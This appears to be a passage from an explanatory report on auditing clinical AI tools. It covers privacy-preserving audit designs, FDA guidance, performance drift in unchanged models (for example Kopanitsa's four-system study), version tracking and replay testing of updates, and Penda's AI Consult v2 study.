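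All four systems answered the same text, so rewriting probably distorts the comparison between them less than it would distort an error rate. OpenEvidence also led on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, though its accuracy score there was only +14.1. Its lead there makes it less likely that the filter or the rewriting produced its original lead.

Other features of the study give more reason for caution. OpenEvidence collected the data, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey. The questions also came from people who had chosen to use OpenEvidence, who may ask it the kinds of questions it answers well.

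Feng and colleagues contrast their result with that of Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), who found that general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on questions from an institution's own ChatGPT system. Feng and colleagues couldn't work out exactly why the studies disagreed, partly because the other team's questions were not yet public. Feng and colleagues have made their rewritten questions public, so other researchers can rate the answers again.

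### Keeping the records inside the hospital

A hospital can avoid most of these losses by having auditors read the complete notes on its own computers and letting only summary figures leave. HHS gives the example of a health plan reporting that its members' average age is 45, which identifies nobody. Figures for very small groups are riskier. If a table shows one patient over 90 with a missed overdose, the staff on that ward will know who it was, so hospitals often combine or hide such small numbers.

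Outsiders can't check the reviewers' judgements from totals. They have to trust the hospital, which may have paid for the tool and want it to look good. An independent physician could work on site under a confidentiality agreement, but most hospitals will admit only a few.

#### Running the models locally

Language models that help with labelling can also run on the hospital's own computers. Qiu and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to judge whether an AI's diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis. It agreed with a cloud-based model on 548 of 551 acute cases (99.5%), but on only 86–90% of cases from a wider range of specialties. These figures don't show how often physicians would have agreed with the small model. A hospital could reasonably use a small local model for simple matching after checking some of its labels, but difficult cases would need more human review.

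Restrictions on data can also determine which tools an audit covers. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, the researchers could process MIMIC-IV cases only with models they hosted themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro through an outside service, so they tested those two models only on records from a Chinese hospital. Among cases that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55% of those from the Chinese hospital and 76% of those from MIMIC-IV included a potentially harmful decision along the way. These figures don't show that one hospital's cases were harder, because the set of systems differed as well as the patients and records.

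#### Sending the analysis to the data

In a federated evaluation, several hospitals run the same analysis on their own records and send back only the results, as in the FAMOS project at two NHS trusts. The hospitals should return counts, because percentages alone can mislead. Suppose a tool flags 45 of 50 errors at one hospital and 60 of 150 at another. Averaging 90% and 40% gives a sensitivity of 65%, but the tool flagged 105 of 200 errors, or 52.5%.

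When each hospital analyses its own records, the analysis can use exact dates, ages and notes. But all the hospitals must define an error in the same way, and the central team cannot open a surprising case to see what happened. The team could ask each hospital to have a second reviewer check a random sample and report the number of disagreements.

#### Synthetic records

Software can also generate synthetic records, which imitate the patterns in real records without describing real patients. They are useful for testing the audit's code before anyone applies it to PHI. They cannot show how often the tool was wrong last quarter, because the visits they describe never happened. They may also omit rare details, such as an odd local abbreviation that once caused the tool to make an error. Synthetic records are not necessarily private, because a generator can reproduce parts of the real records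 it was trained on.

### What the FDA accepts

In December 2025, the FDA announced that it would not always require identifiable patient data for certain medical device submissions that use real-world evidence. Real-world evidence is clinical evidence drawn from routine sources such as patient records and insurance claims. The agency said it would consider a similar change for drugs and biologics.

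The change is smaller than the announcement suggests, because the guidance still asks companies to try to obtain data on each patient where such data are accessible. If companies can't, the FDA will still evaluate the evidence, but they should explain how the gap affects it. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA loosens restrictions on using patient-level RWD in medical device submissions*, notes that the 2023 draft already recognised that companies can't always get such data, though the draft did not endorse using large de-identified databases.

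The guidance covers companies' submissions to the FDA, not hospitals' own audits, and it is not binding. But it lists monitoring AI devices as a use of real-world data, and recommends that companies describe any changes they made to the data for privacy. Hospitals would do well to include the same description in their audit reports.

The FDA's announcement also does not clearly distinguish identifiable data from data on individual patients. A de-identified table can still have one row per patient, with the tool's output, the reviewer's label and the age group. An outsider can use it to recount the errors, compare subgroups and spot duplicates. An outsider who has only a hospital's totals can't do these checks and has to rely on any the hospital has already done.

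A hospital can therefore address many of the concerns of both privacy advocates and auditors with two levels of access. Its own reviewers, and perhaps a few outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements, read the full records, including those that can't be shared safely. Everyone else gets the de-identified table. To make it harder for the hospital to leave out embarrassing cases, an outside auditor could choose which of the unshared records to review from a list of random codes that reveals nothing about the patients.

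## Whether an unchanged model keeps its performance

If an audit with a fair sample, careful reviewers and complete notes finds that a tool works well, someone who trusts one-time audits could argue that the result holds until someone changes the model. Supporters of continuous monitoring reply that patients, staff and equipment change anyway. Studies that followed models over time give both views some support, but the models' risk estimates have tended to become inaccurate sooner than their rankings of patients.

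### AAPHelp

An early example is AAPHelp, a program from the University of Leeds that estimated the probability of each possible cause of a patient's abdominal pain. Wong, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* that the program's accuracy at a Scottish centre fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years. At first it outperformed every clinician, but by the end it was less accurate than the average resident doctor, whose own accuracy had not changed.

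Susan Clamp, who worked on AAPHelp and co-wrote this history, recalls that doctors gradually stopped using the program for obvious cases. The team never published this observation, but it could explain the whole decline. Suppose the program was right in 90% of obvious cases and 55% of difficult ones, and two-thirds of the early cases were obvious. Its overall accuracy would have fallen from about 78% to 55% once doctors entered only difficult cases, even though its accuracy on each kind of case had not changed.

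However, if the residents' accuracy was measured on the same increasingly difficult cases, it should have fallen too. Its stability would then suggest that the program really got worse.

### How performance changes when the model does not

An unchanged model's performance may change when its mix of patients changes. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model that estimates who will miss an appointment at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the total, and 42% of them were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times. Patients missed 58.5% of the evening appointments, but the model had predicted 31.7%. If the hospitals expanded their evening clinics, the model's overall performance would change even if its performance on each type of appointment stayed the same.

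Some changes are temporary. During heat waves, storms and floods, the same model's AUROC dropped by up to 0.08 from an already weak 0.65. An audit of such a period could therefore make the model look worse than it usually is.

Disease rates also change. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a sepsis model that learned from patients with a 10% sepsis rate and then meets patients with a 20% rate. If sepsis otherwise looks the same, each patient's real odds are the stated odds multiplied by:

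(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25

A patient with a stated risk of 30% now has a real risk of about 49%, although the AUROC stays the same.

Guan and colleagues write that changes in medical practice are a particular problem for language models, because the models' knowledge goes out of date unless someone updates it.

A model's performance can drop suddenly when a hospital changes how it keeps records. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a study of intensive care records in which models that predicted death became abruptly less accurate when the hospital changed its record system in 2008.

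New equipment can have a similar effect. Blum, Morant and colleagues (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026) tested one algorithm on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme and found that its performance varied considerably among three types of machine. A clinic that replaced its machine could get different results from the same software. When Google ran its mammography system silently at 12 NHS sites, the images or patients differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed adjusting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

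Inputs can also go missing or arrive late. Noori and colleagues studied BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care patients in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last measurement of lactate, a sign of poor circulation, was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model seems to have learned to predict lower risk when there is no recent test, because doctors test patients they are worried about.

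BEACON's developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect. But their analysis left out times when blood pressure or lactate measurements were missing, which is when the problem is worst.

### Four systems over 18 to 24 months

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. The organisation did not change the systems' models, input definitions or decision thresholds during that time.

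System A predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, and made 1.24 million predictions for about 105,000 patients. System B predicted sepsis. System C helped doctors in specialist clinics reach a diagnosis. System D used CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

| System | AUROC before use | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
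|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The calibration slope, which is ideally 1, fell in all four systems. In Systems A and B, it fell well before the AUROC did. The AUROC fell most in System D and hardly changed in System C.

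Calibration worsened in the first three months of use, when the slope averaged 0.08 below its value before use. Over the first nine months, it averaged 0.14 below. The decline was gradual, with no sudden failure that staff would probably have noticed.

#### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa then compared the calibration slope with other things that changed over the same period. The table shows standardised coefficients. For example, a coefficient of −0.42 for missing inputs means that the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower when missing inputs were one standard deviation higher.

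| What changed | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs missing | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Delay in receiving data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| How common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late inputs tracked the decline much more closely than demographics did. Systems A and B increasingly lacked recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and parts of the record that staff had not yet completed.

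A hospital can count missing inputs as soon as the tool runs, but the correct answers for System C took two to eight weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa therefore recommends using missing and late inputs as an early warning and checking accuracy once the correct answers are available. The study does not report how often inputs went missing without any loss of calibration, so a hospital can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

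The association is also weaker evidence than the number of predictions suggests, because the analysis used monthly figures and each system supplied only about 18 to 24 data points. Two things that both get steadily worse will appear related even if neither affects the other. The main analysis of all four systems adjusted for time, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Demographics may have mattered little only because they changed little. They could matter much more at a hospital that opened a children's ward.

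### Two audits of System A

Kopanitsa's averages for the first six months and the later period give a rough idea of what two auditors would have found if one had examined System A in month 5 and the other in month 12.

| | Month 5 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (0.82 before use) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Conclusion from AUROC alone | No clear change | Somewhat worse, but still ranks patients fairly well |
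| Calibration slope (1.01 before use) | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Conclusion with calibration | Stated risks already too extreme | Stated risks unreliable without correction |

An auditor who looked only at AUROC in month 5 would have had no reason to expect trouble, because the confidence intervals for 0.81 and 0.82 overlap. But the calibration slope was 0.88, and its confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.94 was entirely below 1.

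The change in calibration could affect patients. System A's calibration intercept fell from 0.02 before use to −0.18 and then −0.36. If each slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, a patient with a stated risk of 60% had a real risk of about 54% in the first six months and 48% later. The later figure comes from these steps:

- stated log-odds: log(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41
- observed log-odds: −0.36 + 0.71 × 0.41 = −0.07
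- observed risk: 48%

If Kopanitsa instead estimated the intercept with the slope held at 1, the real risk for these patients was probably even lower. Ward teams used a fixed threshold to choose whom to review, so they may have spent more time reviewing patients who turned out not to need intensive care.

Both auditors would have been right about the period they studied, but the month 5 result no longer held in month 12. Pooling the whole first year would have given a slope between 0.71 and 0.88, too low for the early months and too high for the later ones.

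### Could successful treatment explain the decline?

Ward teams reviewed a list of System A's high-risk patients, so successful treatment could have made the stated risks look too high. For example, if staff prevented one in five transfers among patients with a real risk of 60%, the observed rate would have been 48%, the same figure as above. The decline could also have grown as staff came to trust the tool.

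*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from King's College Hospital in London, where a patient's haemoglobin level predicted death within 24 hours no better than chance, while age predicted it much better. Very low haemoglobin can be a sign of dangerous bleeding, which, unlike age, doctors can treat. The comparison was deliberately simple and does not show how much of the difference came from treatment.

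Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem but did not model it, so the study does not rule it out. Some of its details nevertheless suggest that treatment was not the only cause:

- System C's outcome was a confirmed diagnosis, which treatment is unlikely to prevent, yet its slope fell from 1.02 to 0.85.
- Between 8.7% and 9.1% of System A's cases ended in intensive care. If that range covers the whole study, staff can't have prevented a large share of transfers unless patients were also becoming sicker.
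- In Systems A and B, how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had little association with calibration. But acknowledging an alert is not the same as treating the patient.

On the other hand, the slope fell about twice as far in Systems A and B as in C and D. Staff in A and B had the best chance to act on a warning before the outcome occurred. The most plausible explanation is that treatment made a real decline look larger, but the published figures can't show by how much.

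Calibration at each level of risk would help to separate the two causes. Successful treatment lowers the observed rate of deterioration among the patients staff treat, who mostly have high scores. Missing tests, unlike treatment, can lead a model to give low scores to patients who then deteriorate, as BEACON did in Bern.

Some of the early decline may also have come from the move from stored to live data, as in the silent runs at Michigan and Stanford. The move would not explain why System A's slope fell further, from 0.88 to 0.71, when it was already live.

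The study also covers only one organisation, and Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so outsiders cannot check whether other users of the same products saw a similar decline. The study excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or given a new threshold. Those systems may have had the most obvious problems or the most attentive staff, so the four that remained may not be typical.

### Systems that stayed stable

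An unchanged model may get worse over time, but this is not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls decline a potential risk. It discusses a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse, and warns against taking this to mean that 91% of clinical tools will decline, because the combinations came from several fields.

The best evidence of stability comes from a deployed system for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of patients about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023. Ophthalmologists labelled photographs from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. For severe disease, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. Results for broader categories of disease were similar to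 those of earlier studies.

Brant and colleagues combined all the quarters, so their results do not show whether performance changed over time. But the combined figure limits how far sensitivity could have fallen recently. The sample included 146 patients with severe disease, and the system underrated four of them. If severe cases were spread evenly over time, about 32 came from the final year. Even if all four errors occurred in that year, the system's sensitivity for the year would still have been roughly 87%.

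The study does not report whether the software stayed the same. Several of its authors worked for Google, which helped provide the system. The accuracy figures also leave out photographs too poor to grade. The system could not grade 21% for retinopathy, compared with 13% for the ophthalmologists. If cameras or staff training got worse, the result might be more ungradable photographs instead of lower accuracy.

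The evidence for other tools is less direct. In *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use of an AI Breast Cancer Screening* (Onieva, Louis and colleagues, 2022), the share of mammograms that the software flagged varied by less than 1.5 percentage points over 12 months and 303,222 examinations. The analysis did not check which women had cancer, so the software could have begun to flag the wrong women while its overall rate stayed the same.

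Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) report in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* that an early-warning model at a hospital in Wigan, England, performed consistently on patients admitted through September 2025. They tested it on past records covering less than a year and described this extended check as informal.

#### Stable ranking with changing calibration

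Several longer studies found mixed results. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on later years' records from two German hospitals. None of the AUROCs changed significantly from year to year, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calibration changed for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury.

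No clinician saw these predictions during the test, so staff could not have caused the change by acting on them. This makes it more likely that at least part of the calibration loss in Kopanitsa's study was also real. But the German researchers, some of whom worked for the company behind the models, found no significant change in net benefit, which weighs the cases a model catches against its false alarms. A hospital may be able to tolerate some miscalibration if it uses a model only to decide whom to check, but not if it tells patients their exact risk.

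Guan and colleagues describe a similar result for seven kidney injury models, whose ranking of patients stayed stable over nine years while their calibration worsened. They also cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted death in hospital stayed useful for more than a year and then gradually declined.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared an unchanged model with one retrained every week. Both predicted which children in an emergency department would need admission. The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 0.123 for the unchanged model and 0.113 for the retrained one, where lower is better. This difference is modest, but the unchanged model had a calibration intercept of 0.32, which means that the real odds of admission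 were about 38% higher than it predicted. System A's error was in the opposite direction, so a hospital can't correct an old model by assuming that it always overestimates risk.

These studies do not support a standard expiry date for audits. Six months after auditing a tool, a clinic has better grounds to trust its ranking of patients than its risk estimates, but the clinic should check both if anything important has changed.

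### What one snapshot can reveal about change

An auditor can look for decline within a single snapshot by splitting the results by month. The clinic with the error-flagging tool, for example, reviewed 1,000 visits from July to September and found 40 treatment errors, or only about 13 a month. If the tool flagged 10 of 13 in September, its sensitivity would be 77%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 95%. With an interval that wide, the clinic could detect a collapse in sensitivity but not a gradual decline.

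Small groups can also produce false alarms. In Bern, the difference between BEACON's AUROC for men and for women rose to 0.31 in one 18-day period and then shrank. Noori and colleagues think the rise was probably due to the small number of patients.

The clinic can measure how often inputs are missing much more precisely than it can measure error rates, because the count needs no reviewers and can include every visit in the quarter. If the allergy list was missing from 5% of notes in July and 15% in September, the clinic would have reason to distrust a good average for the quarter, even if the monthly error rates were too uncertain to show a change. The clinic should also record how long each input took to arrive and how often the tool raised a flag.

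An audit should include visits with missing inputs, to avoid repeating the mistake BEACON's developers made. It can then report the tool's performance with and without the allergy list. Suppose the tool catches 80% of errors when it has the list and 50% when it doesn't, and errors are equally common in visits with and without the list. If the list is missing from 10% of visits, overall sensitivity is 77%. If that share rose to 40%, sensitivity would fall to 68%.

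If the director needs a sensitivity of at least 70%, the auditors can state in their report that the result no longer applies once more than a third of visits lack an allergy list. The clinic can check that share every week without asking a physician to review another note, although this check would miss a decline in performance from other causes.

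## Whether a result carries over to the next version

The clinic's weekly check on missing allergy lists works only while the tool stays the same. If the vendor updates the tool in November, the director has to decide whether an audit of July to September still applies. That depends on what changed, which can be hard to find out.

### What counts as a version

What users see depends as much on the details around a trained model as on the model itself, according to Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*. Their list includes the code that prepares the data, the thresholds, the connections to other systems and the supporting software. For a tool built on a language model, the prompt and any documents it searches belong on the list too. All of these changes to the clinic's tool could affect an audit's results while the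 product and the model keep their names:

| Part of the version | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider puts a new release behind the same name | Different risk estimates for the same note |
| Prompt | The vendor adds an instruction to ignore small dosing differences | Fewer false alarms, more missed errors |
| Reference documents | The clinic loads a new treatment guideline | Flags on doses that used to pass |
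| Threshold | The clinic raises the threshold from 50% to 60% | Fewer flags, more missed errors |
| Preparation of inputs | The software starts to cut long notes short | Missed errors at the end of long notes |
| Interface | Flags move from a pop-up window to a side panel | The same flags, but fewer clinicians read them |
| Trigger | The tool runs when a clinician signs a prescription, instead of when the note closes | A different set of visits |

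In the clinic's snapshot of 1,000 visits, 50 were flagged with a stated risk of 50% and another 50 with a stated risk of 70%. A threshold of 60% would remove the 50 lower-risk flags, ten of which pointed to real errors. Sensitivity would fall from 75% to 50%, and the positive predictive value would rise from 30% to 40%.

Even a version number can be misleading. In *CareGraph* (Ghawate and Patil, 2026), three different prompts ran under one version label. The system summarises several years of a patient's health records, and its developers tested it on 80 synthetic patients. Of the 79 summaries it completed, 19 used the first prompt, four the second and 56 the third. Summaries took an average of 27 seconds with the first prompt and 40 seconds with the third. Some summaries from the first prompt cited the system's map of links between items in the record, but none from the third did.

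The prompts may not explain all of these differences, because the developers introduced them one after another while the mix of health problems was also changing. The developers could tell the prompts apart only because they had stored a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text.

### Locked algorithms and planned changes

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised so far typically used "locked" algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time and does not change with use, as Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* explains. The manufacturer can still change the algorithm, but a change that goes beyond the original authorisation will probably need another FDA review.

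A law passed in December 2022 gave manufacturers another route, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain:

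- a description of each planned change, specific enough to test
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025 and kept these three parts. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), this edition also covers when a change still needs a new application.

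Under the 2024 edition, the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and compares the updated device with both the original and the most recent version. If the update fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

Comparing an update only with the previous version could hide a slow decline. Suppose a manufacturer accepts a loss of up to one percentage point in sensitivity. Five updates that each lost 0.8 points would all pass, although the device would have lost four points in total. If updates were compared with the original version instead, the second would fail because the total loss would have reached 1.6 points.

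These plans can help auditors because the FDA recommends that labelling describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance. But a plan may allow a manufacturer to adapt a device to each site, so two hospitals can have different versions of the same product. Changes too small to need FDA review fall outside the plan, and the manufacturer records them in its own files. An auditor should ask the manufacturer for a list of every change made during the audited period.

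A manufacturer can also plan only for changes it expects. According to Health Data Management, researchers from INSEAD and Harvard Law School argued in *Science* that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and less on planning future changes.

Hospitals can't yet rely on such plans for tools that use language models. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA recognises that a generative AI device could change because another company updates the underlying model, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device and has asked how they could detect and respond to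 these updates.

The paper contains 26 questions and is not guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Taylor reports that the FDA's planned guidance for fiscal year 2027 includes a first draft on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their lives.

### When the provider changes or retires the model

A hospital that uses a language model over the internet can't stop the provider from updating it, and an old release may become unavailable, as Kozłowski (2026) warns in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*.

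The provider may have withdrawn a model by the time an audit of it is published. The clinic has to wait until 29 December for the last of its follow-up data, and the reviewers still have to read the notes. Agweyu and colleagues' audit of consultations from the third quarter of 2024 came out in 2026.

The audit remains valid for the period it covers, because anyone with access can still score the saved responses. But nobody can run a withdrawn model on new cases, so the auditors couldn't find out how it would have handled visits where clinicians chose not to use it, or whether it would have given the same advice twice for the same case.

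A hospital can reduce the risk by requesting a dated release instead of a general model name, and by asking the vendor to announce retirements early enough for the hospital to test the replacement. It could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers and keep it for as long as necessary, but it would then have to maintain the model itself and might miss out on better ones.

### A benchmark that its author could not repair

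In July 2026, Kozłowski audited his own pilot study, in which versions had not been logged properly. The pilot compared two prompts, A and B, across five families of AI models that write chest X-ray reports. With 30 X-ray studies, the design called for 300 reports.

Because of a programming mistake, Claude was given a third prompt for all 60 of its reports, although the files were labelled A or B. Any difference between its two sets of reports was therefore ordinary variation between runs. Kozłowski had to infer from the code which prompt Claude had received, because the project had not kept the requests it sent.

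| Problem | Could the saved files repair it? |
|---|---|
| The analysis compared results from different cases | Yes, by matching each case and finding |
| Nobody recorded exactly which model release answered some requests | No |
| Claude never received prompt A or B | No, because the planned comparison never took place |
| Four X-rays reached the models with black and white reversed | No, because the models would have to read them again |

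The first problem arose because three reports were missing or empty. The original analysis removed missing results separately for each combination of model and prompt, then matched the remaining results by their position in the list, so after the first gap it compared different cases. Correcting this raised the number of nominally significant comparisons only from 26 to 27 out of 45. But Kozłowski withdrew the model ranking and the claims about prompts, because no calculation could supply the missing information.

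This was one small benchmark, audited by the person who built it, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are in hospitals. Kozłowski's recommendations would still suit a clinical tool. They include saving the exact prompt when the software sends it, the model name requested, the model name the provider returns, the settings, the time and whether a complete response arrived. If the provider doesn't identify the specific release, the auditors should say so and limit their claims. Kozłowski has not yet tried the full set on a new project.

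### Replaying old cases

Before switching versions, a hospital can run the saved inputs from old cases through the new version and compare the results with the old ones. This requires each record as it stood when the tool first ran. If reviewers have already decided whether each case contained an error, the hospital can reuse their labels to score the new version's flags. Checking written advice takes more work because reviewers have to read the new responses.

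Suppose a hospital replays 1,000 labelled cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 40 old errors and makes 25 new ones, so accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. McNemar's test asks whether the difference between 40 and 25 could easily be luck. It ignores the 935 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong:

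χ² = (40 − 25)² ÷ (40 + 25) = 3.46

This gives a *p*-value of 0.063. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A common correction for small counts raises the *p*-value to 0.08. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, so the new version is probably better but may not be. The hospital would need about 2,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of the size observed.

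Using the same cases for both versions makes the comparison much more precise. If the hospital had found the same accuracies in two separate samples of 1,000 cases, the *p*-value would have been about 0.25. But the hospital has to match the results by case number and count a missing response as a failure, or it could repeat the mistake in Kozłowski's pilot.

The 25 new errors deserve attention whatever the *p*-value. In a hospital that handles 1,000 cases a month, they would amount to about 300 a year. Clinicians may have learned where the old version was unreliable, but they have no experience of these errors, which occur in cases the old version got right. Someone should read all 25 before the switch. If the 40 fixed errors were mostly false alarms and several of the new ones are missed overdoses, the hospital could reasonably reject the update even though it is more accurate overall.

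Some of the 65 changes may be random, because a language model can answer the same question differently on another run. The hospital can check this by running the old version twice while it is still available. If the second run fixed 20 errors and made 20 others, much of the difference between versions would be random variation between runs.

A vendor may also change the model and the prompt together. Replay then measures their combined effect, and the hospital would have to run the new model with the old prompt to learn how much each contributed.

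### What replay misses

A new version can do very well on saved cases and still cause problems in use. Ghawate and Patil tested two versions of CareGraph's safety rules, which look for dangerous wording in its summaries, on the same 39 examples. The old rules classified 21 correctly and the new ones 38, with no false alarms. But when the new rules checked the summaries of the synthetic patients, they removed 56 findings or suggestions, most of them apparently by mistake. The rules had flagged harmless phrases such as "start date" near the name of a drug.

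More fresh examples could have revealed that problem. No set of saved cases can show how clinicians will respond to a new version, because they made the recorded decisions after seeing the old one. Suppose 1,000 visits contain 40 treatment errors, and the new version flags more of them but also raises more false alarms:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged | 100 | 200 |
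| Real errors flagged | 30 | 34 |
| Share of correct flags that clinicians act on | 60% | 35% |
| Errors corrected | 18 | 12 |

Replay would show sensitivity rising from 75% to 85% and the number of flags doubling, but not that clinicians had started to dismiss the flags. Clinicians could also act on more flags than before, if clearer explanations persuaded them to act on ones they used to ignore.

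The hospital can test the new version on live data from current patients without showing clinicians the output. To study how clinicians respond, it has to show them the output, perhaps in one department at first, and measure how often they accept good and bad advice.

### The cost of standing still

Freezing a version makes a change in results easier to explain. If errors increase while the tool stays the same, the hospital can look for a cause in the patients, the inputs or the staff. If the vendor also changed the prompt during that period, the hospital has to rule that out too.

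Frequent updates also leave too little time to measure each version. The clinic has about 40 treatment errors a quarter, so it would need to keep one version for almost two years to collect the roughly 290 errors required for a precise estimate of sensitivity.

Two years is a long time to keep an inferior tool. If the new version in the replay example really makes 15 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, waiting six months to switch would lead to 90 avoidable errors at a hospital with 1,000 cases a month. Many organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model three years after the more accurate version 2 came out. The FDA considers the ability to improve through repeated changes one of the greatest potential benefits of AI devices.

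A hospital can match its test to what changed in the new version. If only the threshold changes, it can recalculate the results from stored risk scores in an afternoon. If the model or prompt changes, it needs to replay stored cases through the new version and have some cases freshly reviewed, and it should decide beforehand which new errors would rule out the update. If only the interface changes, a replay will give the same answers as before, so the hospital has to observe clinicians using the new interface.

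## Whether good audit scores mean better outcomes for patients

In January 2025, Penda changed the trigger, prompt and interface of AI Consult, so its earlier audits, of 100 cases and of 1,469 encounters, no longer described the tool its clinicians were using. Two larger studies of the new version, v2, took place by mid-2025. Both compared clinicians with and without the tool, so readers can check whether high ratings from reviewers coincided with better outcomes for patients.

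### From a button to a background check

Clinicians had to request advice from v1 by pressing a button, and they often didn't. With v2, the software sends the visit record to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes typing in certain fields, such as clinical notes, diagnosis or medications. Korom and colleagues describe three possible responses. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can still reject the advice.

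Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. Speed mattered for the same reason, and Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast.

The prompt uses examples to set the threshold for each colour. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. Penda relaxed the rules for gaps in the patient's history after early tests produced too many red alerts.

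### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Penda gave v2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For the second group, the software still ran but stored its alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

During the first month, an induction period, Penda revised the prompts and alert thresholds and rebuilt part of the software because responses were too slow. An audit of February's visits would have treated several versions of the system as one. The main analysis starts on 1 March, after most of this work.

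Physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the whole study, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Penda had removed details that could identify patients. The 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, also rated the visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

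| Type of error | Physicians' ratings | GPT-4.1's ratings | o3's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 13% relative reduction, this implies that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it.

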